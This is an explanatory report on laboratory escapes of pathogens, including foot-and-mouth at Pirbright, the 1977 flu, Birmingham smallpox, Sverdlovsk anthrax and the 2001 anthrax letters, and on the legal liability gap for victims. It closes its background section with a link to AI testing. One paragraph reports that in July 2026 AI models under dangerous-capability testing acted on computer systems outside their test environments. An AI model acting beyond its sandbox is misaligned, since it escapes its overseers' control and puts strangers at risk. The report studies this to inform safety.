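# Gain-of-function research accidents, the liability gap for research harms, and what they suggest for AI development

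## Background: dangerous research, laboratory accidents and legal liability

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is harmless, but a small part makes dangerous microbes more dangerous in the hope of learning how epidemics start and how to prepare for them. Scientists and governments have argued about that part since 2011, and much of the argument concerns accidents. Laboratories sometimes lose control of the microbes they study, and the people who then fall ill or lose their livelihoods may never have heard of the experiment. Negligence law, which courts developed for more ordinary accidents, mostly determines whether anyone has to compensate them.

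### Two meanings of "gain of function"

In the broad sense, gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives a living thing a new ability. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, mention microbes that make human insulin. Scientists put the human insulin gene into a bacterium, which then produces a steady supply of the hormone for people with diabetes. Nobody would expect an epidemic if some of those bacteria escaped from the laboratory.

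H5N1, the bird flu strain at the centre of the debate, occasionally infects people, mostly through contact with animals, but does not spread easily between people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that in the early 2000s it killed about 60% of people with known infections. In work that became public in 2011, two laboratory groups altered bird flu viruses of this kind so that they spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. The function gained was the ability to spread between mammals. H5N1 has not caused a pandemic in large part because it lacks this ability in humans.

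In policy debates, "gain-of-function" usually refers more narrowly to experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. The greatest worry is potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease if they escaped. Imperiale, a virologist who advised the US government on the 2011 papers, estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work.

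The current official definition of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has two parts. First, the work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- a more harmful agent
- an agent that defeats immunity or a vaccine
- an agent that resists treatment or evades detection
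- an agent that is more stable or spreads more easily
- an agent that infects new hosts or tissues
- a host population that is more susceptible
- an extinct or eradicated agent brought back

Second, the work must be capable of causing serious consequences for society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. The insulin bacterium meets neither condition. Intent is not required, which makes sense because experiments can strengthen a virus unintentionally.

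### Laboratories and their accidents

Laboratories grade their precautions by four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on open benches with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for microbes that cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard. Staff keep outsiders out during work and use a safety cabinet or similar enclosure for anything that might splash or create a fine mist. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and the building has special engineering. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, typically those that spread through the air, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment.

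The standard account of these levels in the United States is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. Its editors describe it as advice rather than regulation, although some funders require grant recipients to follow it. The institution chooses the level for each project in consultation with the scientist in charge, so the organisation that wants to run an experiment is the first to judge how dangerous it is.

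Laboratory accidents fall into three kinds. In the mildest, a worker catches the microbe, perhaps from a needle or a splash, and the infection goes no further. In the second, the microbe leaves the building, through a faulty drain or in the body of a worker who feels well enough to go home, but infects nobody outside. In the worst, it leaves the building and spreads. The last two are escapes, meaning that a hazard under study has unintentionally left the place meant to contain it. A torn glove can lead to any of the three. Making a virus more transmissible does not change how often gloves tear, but it raises the odds that a torn glove leads to an epidemic. It is hard to say how often each kind of accident happens in the United States because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, no single repository collects all the incident reports.

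### What a victim has to prove

A person harmed by someone else's carelessness can sue for negligence. The claimant has to prove four things by the "greater weight" of the evidence (Open Casebook, *Negligent Torts*), which means showing that each is more likely true than not.

The first element of negligence is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the claimant or a class of people that includes the claimant. A judge decides whether a duty exists. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, the starting assumption is that it does, unless a special rule excludes it. The second element is breach, which means the defendant did less than a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. The third is causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between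 them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The fourth is that the claimant suffered a kind of loss the law recognises. Illness, death and property damage qualify, but pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property, often does not.

Some activities carry strict liability instead, which means that the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes this as the exception, reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. US courts call these abnormally dangerous activities, and identify them largely by whether serious risk remains despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach but must still prove causation, and may recover nothing if the loss is purely financial.

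A good claim can also fail for reasons unrelated to the accident. Governments run some of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and under sovereign immunity nobody can sue a government unless it has consented or a statute makes an exception. Other defendants are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages a court would award. A plaintiff who won $1 billion from an institute that owns $50 million would collect at most $50 million before legal fees.

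### One escape, five victims

Suppose a technician at a research institute works with a flu virus that colleagues have altered to spread between mammals. The technician doesn't notice a torn glove and carries the virus home on the bus. Within a week a neighbour is in hospital. The virus reaches a pig farm, and officials slaughter the herd. They also quarantine the town, which closes a shop for two months. The outbreak seems to end, but six months later a person in another country, with no connection to the town, falls ill with a descendant of the same virus.

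The technician has the clearest facts but often cannot sue, because employees in the United States usually give up the right to sue their employer for negligence in exchange for workers' compensation. It generally pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages, regardless of fault. These payments are fairly dependable but limited, and they normally include nothing for pain.

The neighbour's loss is easy to establish, since bodily illness is the harm negligence law handles most readily. Duty may be harder, because the institute's lawyers can argue that it owed care to its own staff and not to everyone its staff might meet. The neighbour also has to show that this infection came from this laboratory, which is difficult because flu is common. Genetic sequencing could help a good deal if the altered virus carries changes that no natural strain has, but much less if the institute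 had been studying an ordinary strain already in circulation. Finally, the neighbour has to prove breach, meaning that the laboratory was careless. A torn glove isn't enough, since gloves tear in careful laboratories too, and the evidence of carelessness (training records, maintenance logs, earlier near misses) is in the institute's own files.

Dead pigs are damaged property, so the farmer's loss is also of a kind the law recognises. But officials killed the pigs, some of which may have been healthy, so the institute can argue that the slaughter order caused the loss. It can also argue that it owed no duty to livestock owners. A second farmer, whose pigs stay healthy but cannot go to market because of the quarantine, has lost only money and is in the same position as the shopkeeper.

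Even if the shopkeeper can prove that the institute was careless and that its carelessness closed the shop, the claim will probably fail. Farnsworth (2016) gives a close parallel in *The Economic Loss Rule*. If a trucker carelessly wrecks a bridge and a restaurant on the far side loses its customers, the restaurant generally has no claim against the trucker. Most US jurisdictions refuse negligence claims for money lost through interrupted commerce, as Judge Blackburne-Rigsby noted in adopting the rule for the District of Columbia. One of the main reasons is the fear of unlimited liability. A quarantine closes hundreds of businesses, and their suppliers and employees lose money in turn. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement of this area of law, rejects the idea that financial loss is inherently less serious, and courts do make exceptions, for fishermen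 among others. Applied to a laboratory escape, the rule has the odd result that the argument against liability gets stronger as the economic damage spreads.

The stranger abroad was as ill as the neighbour, but has to trace the virus back to the institute through months of infections, most of which nobody recorded. Even with a perfect trace, a court may find the illness too remote from a torn glove. The stranger also needs a court with jurisdiction over the institute, and if the institute belongs to a government, immunity may end the case before the court considers the glove. By the time the court rules, earlier claimants may have taken all the institute's assets.

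### The liability gap and what it does to safety

The liability gap is the difference between the harm an activity causes and the part of that harm the law makes those responsible pay for. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan discuss two sources of this gap, defendants who are never sued and defendants who cannot pay. The shopkeeper's case adds a third, because the defendant there may be sued, able to pay and plainly at fault, and still owe nothing.

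The liability gap leaves victims with uncompensated losses. It also weakens safety, because a laboratory that expects to pay less for accidents has less reason to prevent them. In the standard economic model, a laboratory spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident would do harm *h*. Society is best off when the total of care and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. A laboratory that would have to pay for all the harm faces the same total, so it chooses the right amount of care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the case where the injurer's assets, *y*, are smaller than *h*. A laboratory in that position can lose at most *y*, so it minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead and spends too little on care.

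The shortfall can be very large. Suppose a safety measure removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that would do $10 billion in harm. The measure is worth a thousandth of that harm, or $10 million, to society, but only $50,000 to a laboratory that has $50 million in assets and can't lose more than that. If the measure costs $100,000, a laboratory that considers only its own finances will turn it down, even though the benefit to society is 100 times the cost.

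The figure shrinks again because the source of an escape is hard to prove. If victims could trace only one escape in ten, the measure would be worth $5,000 to the laboratory. The textbook remedy, which Shavell sets out, is to raise damages in proportion, so that the one defendant in ten who gets caught pays ten times the harm. That cannot work here, because raising the bill from $10 billion to $100 billion doesn't change the incentives of an institute that has only $50 million to lose.

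Voluntary insurance does not close the gap either. If the laboratory bought cover for the full $10 billion, 99.5% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a defendant who takes proper care owes nothing. If the chance of escape is 2 in 1,000 and the measure halves it, the measure still saves the laboratory $50,000 in expected liability under strict liability. Under negligence, if a court would count the measure as part of reasonable care, adopting it cuts the laboratory's expected liability from $100,000 to zero. This incentive is twice as large, but still only a hundredth of what the measure is worth to society.

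Negligence also has a weakness. The careful laboratory in this example exposes the public to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss and pays nothing for it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to ask whether to run the experiment at all. Shavell makes the general point that people do too much of a risky activity under a negligence rule, and that the excess matters more as the expected harm grows. For research that creates a hazard on purpose, the decision to go ahead may matter more than safety precautions such as air filters.

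The $50,000 reflects only the threat of damages, so a real laboratory might spend more. Researchers are often the first to fall ill in an accident, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. A funder can withdraw a grant without proving causation, and regulators can require a safety measure regardless of the laboratory's assets. The weaker the threat of damages, the more safety depends on these other pressures.

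Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of the same problem. Their dangerous-capability tests measure what harm an AI model could do, often after its usual refusals have been removed. In July 2026, models under test acted on computer systems outside their test environments. As in pathogen research, the developer chooses the experiment and strangers may suffer some of the harm. Some of the lessons from pathogen research may not carry over, however, because AI models differ from viruses.

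## 1960 to 1979: early escapes and the difficulty of proving them

Most of the obstacles in the torn-glove example had turned up in real life by 1980. Investigators could name the laboratory in three of the four outbreaks described here, but no court established how the microbe got out in any of the four.

### The Surrey auctioneers

Foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out at Worplesdon in Surrey on 18 January 1960. The virus was an African type that a research institute at nearby Pirbright kept for its experiments. No evidence pointed to imported goods as the source, so the agriculture minister told Parliament that the virus must have escaped from the institute, according to Hansard (1960), the official record of parliamentary debates.

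Government vets and the institute's director could not find out how the cattle were infected. Their best guess was that particles drifted out through the ventilators of an isolation compound and settled on the ground nearby, and that a wild animal or bird carried them to the cattle. The institute agreed to study its ventilation further, put one fence around all its isolation units and stop growing crops inside it that attracted wildlife.

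Meanwhile the government had closed the cattle markets at Guildford and Farnham, and two firms of auctioneers sued for their lost profits. Mr Justice Widgery decided their case in 1965 as a preliminary issue, meaning he assumed the facts they alleged were true and considered only whether the law would give them a remedy. His judgment, which courts still follow on laboratory escapes, therefore contains no finding that a virus escaped or that anyone was careless.

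The auctioneers argued that the institute was liable because it should have foreseen their losses. Widgery agreed that the losses were foreseeable. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* he called an escape "a tragedy which can foreseeably affect almost all businesses in that area", and listed hauliers without animals to carry, dairymen short of milk and feed merchants short of customers. He added that the scale of the potential losses could not by itself take away the auctioneers' rights. They lost because of the kind of harm they had suffered. As the solicitor Alan Bannister explains in *Foot & Mouth outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent*, the institute had to take care because its virus might infect cattle, so it owed that care to cattle owners, and the auctioneers owned no cattle.

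A farmer with infected cattle had a much stronger claim, because his property was damaged and the institute owed him a duty of care directly. But he would still have had to prove that the institute was careless, even though the minister had called its precautions strict and the farmer didn't know how the virus got out.

An old rule might have spared him that. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself. The case made anyone who brings onto land something likely to do damage if it escapes, and who is using the land in an unusual way, strictly liable for the damage that naturally follows an escape. American law on abnormally dangerous activities partly descends from this rule. A stock of foot-and-mouth virus seems to fit the rule well.

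The auctioneers also relied on this rule, without success. According to the summary of *Weller* in Lloyd's Law Reports (1965), Widgery restricted it to "proximate and direct consequences", which include infected cattle but not cancelled auctions. Another judge followed him in 2009, after a second escape from Pirbright, reasoning that claimants should not get around the limits of negligence by giving it a different name. That account comes from *D Pride & Partners (a firm) & ors v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) by Old Square Chambers, whose barristers acted for the institute. By then the House of Lords had also ruled out personal injury claims under *Rylands v Fletcher*. So although the rule seems made for laboratory escapes, in England it may cover harm to a farmer's herd but not injury to the farmer.

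### Asilomar and rules that came with grants

In the 1970s, molecular biologists tried to set rules for their research before anyone had been hurt. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put the result into bacteria, which is gain-of-function research in the broad sense. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria. The request had no legal force.

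The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, though a few experiments remained off limits. For riskier work, they wanted better rooms and equipment, as well as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

This was only an agreement among scientists until June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on it. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, banned some experiments and required institutions to review the work. A university that ignored them could lose its federal grants, but a company with no federal grant was free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none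 became law.

The 1976 guidelines, as conditions on grants, could help prevent accidents, but they created no compensation fund, did not require laboratories to carry insurance and did not change the burden of proof. They were useful to an injured person mainly because a lawyer could point to a written standard that the laboratory had broken and argue that a reasonable laboratory would have followed it.

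### An influenza virus from the 1950s

Scientists name influenza A viruses after two proteins on their surface. H1N1 viruses circulated in people until 1957, when a new type, H2N2, caused a pandemic and displaced them. In May 1977 H1N1 reappeared in north-eastern China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon around the world. According to *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006), the illness was generally mild and almost entirely restricted to people under 25, because older people had been exposed to H1N1 before it disappeared. Some people died, mostly older ones, though estimates of the number vary widely.

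The genes of the H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 closely resembled those of a virus isolated in 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, so twenty years of unnoticed circulation should have changed this one a great deal. Influenza also has no known dormant phase that would have let it persist unchanged in a patient. Storage in a freezer would easily explain the match, since a frozen virus does not evolve. Some accounts call the two viruses identical, but *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* (2010) describes them only as similar. It still concludes that the virus had probably been kept in an unidentified laboratory.

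The two remaining explanations for how the virus got out are an ordinary laboratory accident and a trial of a live vaccine, in which researchers give people a weakened virus to make them immune. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, point out that many samples from 1977 were sensitive to temperature, a trait that vaccine developers select for when they weaken a virus. Other samples lacked the trait. This mixture could equally have come from a badly weakened vaccine or from an accident during experiments to produce one.

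The timing also points towards vaccine work. In early 1976 an H1N1 virus related to swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, which revived interest in vaccines. That April a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the New Jersey virus. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* explains that the experts had heard investigators outside Western Europe were planning to test such vaccines. The warning concerned a different H1N1 virus from the one that came back a year later. These events show that people had a reason to thaw old H1N1 stocks, but they don't show that anyone did.

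Not everyone accepts the laboratory explanation. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* notes that one gene segment resembles that of a 1947 strain, so the 1977 virus may have been a mixture of two older ones. Such a mixture could form naturally or in a laboratory. This is a fair point about the details, but it doesn't explain where a natural mixture would have spent twenty years without evolving. The same paper argues that a laboratory responsible for the outbreak would have noticed and admitted it by now. This is much less convincing, given how long the Soviet government concealed what happened at Sverdlovsk two years later.

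The two explanations would have given victims different legal claims. After a laboratory accident, they would claim that somebody contained the virus carelessly, and after a vaccine trial, that somebody deliberately gave people a virus that was still too strong. Either claim would have needed a defendant. Dhawan and colleagues recount that Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and that Western scientists mostly kept quiet to protect their working relations with them during the Cold War. The genetic evidence could not settle where the virus came from either. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024), it suggests that the virus had been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it, so it may not have got out where doctors first found it. Nobody could sue, even though this is probably the most widespread harm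 that a laboratory or vaccine trial has ever caused by accident.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill on 11 August 1978 and died of smallpox a month later. Her mother caught it from her and recovered. Nobody had reported another case anywhere since October 1977, and Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The government asked R. A. Shooter, a microbiologist, to investigate.

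The source of Parker's virus was comparatively easy to identify. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) describes how Keith Dumbell, a London virologist, compared the virus with the Birmingham laboratory's stocks and found it indistinguishable from a strain called Abid. The laboratory had received Abid that May and was working with it in late July. It also held hybrids of smallpox and cowpox that scientists had made in 1963, work that was closer to what people now call gain-of-function research. The match with Abid, an ordinary strain, ruled out the hybrids as the cause of Parker's death.

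The inquiry found many problems with the laboratory. Work had increased as much as tenfold since May, as staff hurried to finish before the research was due to end in December. The safety cabinet was too small, so they handled infected cultures on the open bench, sometimes 90 dishes in a session. During this work they walked into the outer room in the same gowns and gloves. WHO inspectors who visited in May had considerable reservations about the facilities. Henry Bedson, the professor in charge, accepted some of their recommendations and rejected others.

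The route was harder to establish. Investigators released harmless tracer particles in the laboratory and looked for them elsewhere in the building. Some travelled up a service duct into a little-used room on the floor above, where Parker used a telephone several times a day to order photographic supplies. She placed an unusually large number of orders on 25 July, when staff were working with Abid. Shooter thought the duct was the most probable route, mainly because it was the only one that would explain why Parker was infected and almost no one else was. The other possible route was through a colleague who regularly went into the outer laboratory and had visited Parker's studio once or twice that week.

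The report acknowledges how uncertain this was. The investigators knew of no proven case in which smallpox had spread through the air from laboratory cultures, and neither route seemed able to deliver a large dose. They could not interview Parker, or Bedson, who had taken his own life that September. The date is also a problem, because infection on 25 July would mean 17 days before the first symptoms, the top of the range the report gives for smallpox, which usually takes 10 to 12. Staff handled Abid again on 28 July and 1 August, which would fit better, but then the busy day on the telephone would no longer help explain the infection.

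There was also a gap in vaccination, whichever route the virus took. The laboratory vaccinated its own staff every year, and cleaners, porters and visiting engineers every two years, but it did not offer vaccination to the people who worked upstairs. Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966. That year, an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox infected 73 people in the region. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the same studio, though most people at the time blamed travellers from abroad.

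The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university under section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their employees as far as is reasonably practicable. Ministers held back Shooter's report while the case was pending (Hansard, 1979). The magistrates dismissed the case in October 1979, according to BBC News' *How smallpox claimed its final victim*.

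The magistrates never published their reasons, so any account of why the prosecution failed is partly guesswork, but the duct theory did badly in court. Several experts testified that airborne infection through the duct was highly improbable, including Dumbell, whose own tests had traced the virus to the laboratory. Mark Pallen, who wrote a book about the outbreak, told BBC News that the theory "was not really believed by anyone in the know". Doubts about the duct do not weaken the match with the Abid strain or excuse the failings over gowns and gloves. But a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it is difficult to show that better precautions would have saved someone when nobody knows how she caught the disease.

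Her family did better in the civil claim. In June 1980 an MP asked the government to publish the report "in view of the admission of liability made by Birmingham university", and the minister did not dispute the phrase in reply (Hansard, 1980). A month later the minister wrote in the report's foreword that the university still considered itself in no way at fault. According to press accounts, Parker's husband received £25,000 in August 1981, after a claim by her trade union. A defendant can agree to pay without agreeing on what happened, and the standard of proof is lower in a civil claim. As Parker's employer, the university also could not argue that it owed her no duty of care. English law, unlike most American workers' compensation schemes, lets employees sue their employers for negligence.

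The regulator could prosecute only because the laboratory belonged to a university. In a Commons debate in early 1979, recorded in Hansard, the MP Doug Hoyle pointed out that an identical laboratory in the National Health Service could not have been prosecuted, because the Crown was immune. The junior employment minister, John Grant, replied that the Act bound Crown bodies as much as anyone else, but he accepted that inspectors could not enforce it against them and had to rely on special notices, which those bodies had so far obeyed. Grant also promised regulations requiring every laboratory that handled the most dangerous pathogens to notify the regulator of its plans. Until then the controls had been voluntary. Shooter's findings led to new rules even though a court threw out the case against the university.

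### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million east of the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Posters warned against buying uninspected meat, and police shot stray dogs. American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. If it was making biological weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

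The Soviet account had some evidence behind it. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, it had been present in the region since before the revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. When Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, they described 96 patients, 79 with the intestinal form that comes from eating infected meat and 17 with the skin form. Documents held by the National Security Archive show that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had doubted the American theory from the start. He found the Soviet case plausible but wanted more evidence.

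Meselson got the chance to collect evidence after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He gave no details, and the head of the committee he had created to oversee biological disarmament soon expressed doubts. Meselson's team arrived that June.

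Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the outbreak from an official list of 68 people who had died, names and dates on gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and bereaved families. It documented 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. The true toll may be higher, as Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who put it at about 105.

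The team then worked out where people had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. Of these, 57 had been, during the day, in a strip about 4 kilometres long from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived in it. Meat would not spread disease in a strip like that, because people from all over a city eat meat.

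The release could be dated from five army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Between those two dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and for the rest of April it blew that way in fewer than 2% of the readings from the city's airport. The livestock deaths, which had been the best evidence for the meat theory, also fitted an airborne release. All six villages that lost animals lay on the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from the compound. The autopsies independently showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

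This evidence identifies the source and the day, and investigators gathered it without the facility's help. It is better proof than they had in Surrey or Birmingham. The amount released is much less certain. The team's estimates ranged from a few milligrams of spores to nearly a gram, depending on how sensitive people are to small doses, and they could not say what the facility had been doing or what had gone wrong. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. That would be carelessness, but the account rests on the word of former insiders, and Western inspectors never got in to check. Alibekov also said that a wind towards the city could have killed hundreds of thousands. That seems far too high, since about 7,000 people lived in the worst-affected area and the study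 documented 66 deaths.

In 1979 none of this could have helped a bereaved family. They would have had to contradict the official cause of death and sue the Soviet military while the KGB held the medical records. Compensation came from a Russian statute of April 1992 that provided payments to the families of the dead. Meselson's team relied on the official list that the government had drawn up from KGB records to make those payments. The families received the money thirteen years after the release, without having to prove anything about Compound 19.

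## 2001 to 2011: what courts said a laboratory owes the public

The families of Sverdlovsk never got their case before a judge, but claimants in two cases in the 2000s did. A Florida widow had lost her husband to anthrax, a harm that negligence law takes very seriously, but she could not be sure who had taken the bacteria or from which laboratory. A group of English farmers knew which site had leaked the virus that hurt their businesses that year, but half of them had not lost any animals.

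### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to media offices in Florida and New York and to two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to ProPublica's *Government Settles Case Brought by First Anthrax Victim for $2.5 Million*. Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, was the first to die, on 5 October.

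The letters were a deliberate crime, but the lawsuits that followed were about carelessness. In December 2003 his widow, Maureen Stevens, and her children sued the United States for more than $50 million. She alleged that the spores came from a strain kept at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and that poor security had let somebody take anthrax from there or from another laboratory that the Army supplied. She also sued Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research contractor, alleging that it had failed to secure its anthrax, check its employees' backgrounds or supervise them properly.

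### Suing the United States

Before 1946, a person injured by the US government's negligence could usually get compensation only if Congress passed a special act. The Federal Tort Claims Act, passed that year, generally allowed such people to sue. Under the Act, the government is liable for its employees' negligence at work if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the negligence happened. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

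Because the Act borrows state law, a claim against a federal laboratory can depend on where the victim was. In *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute*, Kravitch (2007) explained for the federal appeals court that Florida law governed the case. Fort Detrick is in Maryland, but Maryland's courts apply the law of the place of injury.

The government's consent to be sued has large exceptions, one of which is strict liability. Maureen Stevens originally made a strict liability claim against the government as well, but conceded that the Act did not allow it. A private company may be strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity, but the government is liable for the same activity only if somebody proves negligence.

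Another is the discretionary-function exception. The Act, as quoted in Richards's *Federal Tort Claims Act Reader*, excludes claims over an official's exercise of "a discretionary function or duty", even if the official used that discretion badly. The exception is meant to stop judges from second-guessing government policy through negligence suits. Courts apply it in two steps, taken from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz by Berkovitz*, a 1988 case about a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine.

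A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a binding rule prescribed exactly what to do, there was no discretion to protect, so the Berkovitz family could sue over their allegation that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without test data its own rules required. If the official did have a choice, the claim fails if it was the kind of choice that involves weighing social, economic or political considerations.

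The protection for policy choices seems to cover some of a government laboratory's most important decisions, such as whether to study anthrax at all, how much to spend on guards and how far to slow research for the sake of security. A technician who leaves a freezer unlocked against a written order has not made a policy choice. Victims can therefore sue over more of a laboratory's mistakes if its safety rules are detailed and binding. The main American biosafety manual is only advice, so a federal laboratory that departed from it might still have made a protected choice.

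A federal court has applied the exception to the Army's conduct at Fort Detrick, in a dispute over polluted groundwater. Midpage's *Pieper v. United States ex rel. Department of Defense* lists that dispute among the relevant rulings. The government also invoked the exception against Maureen Stevens, but it first argued that it had owed her husband no duty.

### A duty to strangers

The law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. A special relationship with the criminal or the victim, such as a hotel's with its guests, can create that duty, but Robert Stevens had no connection with either laboratory. The government and Battelle argued that his widow's claim should therefore fail. Her lawyers replied that she was suing the laboratories for keeping a deadly organism without securing it, not for failing to stop a murderer.

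Daniel Hurley, the trial judge, let both claims go ahead in 2005. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily has to take reasonable care, and someone else's crime does not remove that duty if the crime was part of the foreseeable risk. He cited a case in which criminals in Miami had picked out a British tourist's hire car by its number plate, and a court held that the hire company might have had a duty to warn its customer.

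The comparison is imperfect, because a hire company knows who its customers are. Kravitch suggested closer comparisons with a gun shop owner who keeps leaving the door unlocked at night after earlier thefts, and a construction company that does nothing about security after thieves have repeatedly taken its dynamite. Florida's courts had not decided whether the owner or the company would be liable if a stranger died as a result. In June 2007 the appeals court therefore asked the Florida Supreme Court whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous" materials owes the public reasonable care to stop people from taking and spreading them. It also asked whether, if not, a laboratory would acquire such a duty by failing to respond to earlier losses or thefts.

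In *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*, Anstead (2008) wrote for four of the five justices who took part. He answered yes to the first part of the question, so he did not need to reach the second. The laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, which posed a "virtually unparalleled risk of injury to the general public" if they failed to secure it. In Florida the duty of care grows with the risk, and members of the public can do almost nothing to protect themselves once anthrax is loose. Anstead also treated the difficulty of measuring the risk as a reason to let the case proceed.

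Justice Wells dissented. He thought the majority had applied the wrong area of law, because Florida already had a strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities. That rule protects only people whom the defendant should recognise as likely to be harmed, and no Florida court had extended it to the general public. Wells suspected that the majority had distorted state law to fit the Federal Tort Claims Act, which rules out strict liability. He pointed out that the Act did not cover Battelle, a private organisation.

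Anstead had a good answer to part of this. An activity can be dangerous enough for strict liability and still carry an ordinary duty of care, so a claimant who cannot rely on strict liability should still be able to sue for negligence. Wells's worry about who counts as "the public" is harder to dismiss, because a laboratory that owes care to everyone has no obvious way to estimate its liability for a lapse. But the victims in this case were people who opened or handled post, and it is difficult to think of a narrower group that a laboratory could have identified in advance.

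This ruling would help the neighbour in the torn-glove example a good deal. It concerns theft and does not mention accidental leaks, but an accident should be the easier case because no criminal comes between the laboratory and the victim. However, courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling, and it settles only the first of the four things a negligence claimant has to prove. The Florida justices assumed everything in the complaint was true, including an allegation that samples had been missing from Fort Detrick since 1992. The government later said that any missing material was dead and that it had accounted for all of it.

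### An insider or an outsider

In *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit accepted Florida's answer and returned the case to Judge Hurley. In August 2008, the Justice Department had announced that the letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the Army laboratory who had just taken his own life. He never stood trial, and CBS News reported that his lawyer maintained he was innocent.

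This could have helped the family, since it pointed to the Army's own laboratory, and at first they formally agreed that Ivins was probably the killer. They withdrew that agreement in April 2011. Their reason became clear three months later, when the United States (2011) asked Hurley to end the case.

The government's lawyers argued that the family would lose no matter who had sent the letters. In case it was Ivins, they relied on another exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims "arising out of" assault or battery. Mailing anthrax to someone is a battery, and most appeals courts that had considered the question had read the exception to cover claims that the government carelessly hired or supervised the attacker. The claim could survive only if the government's carelessness had nothing to do with the attacker's job.

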